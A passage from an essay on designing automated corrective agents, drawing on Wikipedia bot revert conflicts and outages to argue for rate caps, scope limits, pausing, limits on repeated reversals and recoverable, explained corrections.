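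Of 561,936 reverts between bots in seven languages, 93.9% were not reverted in return. That is weak evidence that the bots were not in conflict, for the same reason that an unrepeated change is weak evidence of a fault. Sorting the reverts by task gives better evidence. Routine work on redirects and language links accounted for 95.8% of them. After also setting aside slow and one-way reverts, Geiger and Halfaker were left with 3,007 possible cases of conflict, about 0.5% of the total. The sorting relies mainly on edit summaries, which describe what a bot's developer intended. In one case, a faulty bot deleted references under a summary that described the edit as rescuing them. Even so, Geiger and Halfaker make the stronger case in this dispute, because they examined the purpose of the edits.

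A newer but much smaller study, Newcomb and Mangane's *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, reached a similar conclusion. It examined four bots over three weeks in January 2019 and found no conflict between them. But it found a bot that kept reverting people's changes to one page until somebody moved the page to get round it. A count of disputes between bots would not have included that mistake.

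Designers can still learn from the few real conflicts between bots. In August 2009, editors decided to rename a category of articles about video games. An administrator instructed Cydebot to move the articles but forgot to update the page that controlled another bot, RussBot. After Cydebot moved the articles, RussBot moved them all back, and Cydebot moved them again. As in the Reddit outage, people had updated the instructions for one program but not for the other. The conflict ended quickly because RussBot's developer was watching the bot's work.

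### Caps on rate and scope

*Release It!* describes how Reddit's autoscaler terminated many of the site's servers in 16 seconds, too fast for anyone to stop it. Under *Governor*, the handbook also describes the opposite case, a scheduler that starts so many servers that the bill is enormous. An agent therefore needs a cap on adding resources as well as on removing them.

Suppose an agent manages 300 servers and may remove at most five every ten minutes. If it wrongly classes 100 of them as dead and an engineer steps in after 20 minutes, it has removed no more than 15. If the 100 servers really have died, the cap delays the last removals by more than three hours. The engineer can lift the cap after confirming the fault, so in practice the delay mostly lasts only until somebody responds. A looser cap on starting servers shortens the delay further, because the agent can add replacements while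 the suspect servers keep running. A mistake then costs some money but interrupts nobody. The cap never delays the repair of a single crashed server.

Limits on scope determine which changes the agent may act on. Wikipedia's Automoderator reverts edits that a model rates as likely vandalism. According to a deployment plan on Wikimedia Phabricator, it doesn't check new pages, edits by bots, edits to protected pages or reverts. Because it ignores reverts, a person who undoes one of its corrections won't trigger another. A vandal can use the same exemption to restore a vandalized edit, and a human editor then has to deal with it.

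### Pausing and proportionate responses

An agent can also match its response to the evidence. KL and colleagues are extending Meta's system so that a check that narrowly fails on a few machines can lead to a milder response than one that fails badly across a region. The obvious mild response to a suspect release is to pause it, as Azure's Aegis does, because the team responsible can then decide whether to reverse the change or repair it and keep the useful part.

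If the fault is real, pausing the release leaves it on every machine that already has the change. Suppose a new version fails half the requests it handles. If the release is paused at 2% of the machines, about 1% of the site's requests will fail until somebody decides what to do. At 60% of the machines, about 30% will fail. By the earlier comparison, the agent should usually pause if the release is at an early stage, but reverse the change automatically if it has spread widely or the harm is severe.

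Waiting for a person to approve each correction doesn't suit high-volume work. Halfaker and colleagues report that around 2012 Wikipedia's main anti-vandalism bot, ClueBot NG, reverted more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, half of them within five seconds. If it had waited ten minutes for a human decision each time, vandalism would have stayed visible for a total of 6,700 more hours a month, and people would have had to review more than 1,300 cases a day. It is better for an agent like this to act at once and make its corrections easy to undo.

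### Stopping after a repeated reversal

If a change returns after the agent has reversed it, either somebody wants it or something keeps causing it, and reversing it again is unlikely to show which. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Consider implementing a limit on same-user-same-page reverts in Automoderator* describes a plan to limit how often Automoderator can revert the same user on the same page. It mentions that another bot, Salebot, reverts a user only once per article.

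The agent has to keep a record of its corrections for a long time. From April 2010 to October 2012, a bot called Mathbot added links in a long format and a bot called FrescoBot shortened them. FrescoBot ran only every month or two, so an hourly or daily cap would not have affected it. The two bots reverted each other 41 times before anyone noticed. A limit on repeated corrections to the same item would have stopped them within months.

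A limit like this can also leave the wrong version in place. In July 2016 a bug caused the bot CyberBot II to damage references it was supposed to repair. AnomieBOT restored them, and CyberBot II damaged them again. Geiger and Halfaker counted 396 reverts between the two on 15 pages. A limit of one revert per bot per page would have allowed at most 30. But AnomieBOT's corrections were right, and if it had stopped first, the references would have stayed broken. An agent that reaches its limit should therefore tell a person what the disputed change is and how often it has returned.

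The limit also lets intruders and vandals succeed simply by trying again. Where that is a serious risk, the agent can let repeated changes by authorised people stand and keep blocking everyone else's.

### Keeping the reversed change recoverable

An agent should save the current state before it reverses anything, so that people can restore it. Saving files and settings takes little more than storage space, but saving works less well for data held only in memory, such as the contents of Reddit's caches. If the fault is real, the saved copy may contain a leaked password or malicious code, so the agent has to keep it where nothing will run it and few people can read it.

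Wikipedia keeps earlier versions of its articles, so another editor can usually restore a newcomer's text easily. Many newcomers left anyway, so a saved copy is of limited use unless the author knows about it and has somebody to talk to. Halfaker and colleagues found that when newcomers tried to discuss a revert on the article's talk page, editors who had reverted by hand replied in 56% of cases in 2010. Editors using Huggle, a tool for judging edits very quickly, replied in only 7% on average, and the major bots were not programmed to reply. Newcomers had tried to start a discussion with an automated editor 2,250 times.

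A reply makes newcomers slightly more likely to keep editing. Zhou, Chen and Budak (2026), in *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?*, compared newcomers who got an answer to a question they had asked a volunteer mentor with similar newcomers who didn't. About 22% of those who got an answer edited an article in the next 14 days, compared with an estimated 20% of those who didn't. The difference was about half as large when the researchers measured both groups from the same moment. It was larger, at 3.4 percentage points, for questions about rules and norms, which are probably closest to what a newcomer would ask after a revert. The study didn't select people whose edits had been reverted, so it is only indirect evidence that an explanation would bring them back.

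The notice an agent sends after undoing a change should identify the change, explain why the agent undid it, provide a way to restore it, and name someone who will respond. If an authorised person restores the change, the agent should treat that as a signal that the change is intended and leave it alone. Because easy restoration also makes it easier to bring back a faulty change, the agent should keep watching the measurement that caused the alarm and report any further harm to the person who restored the change.
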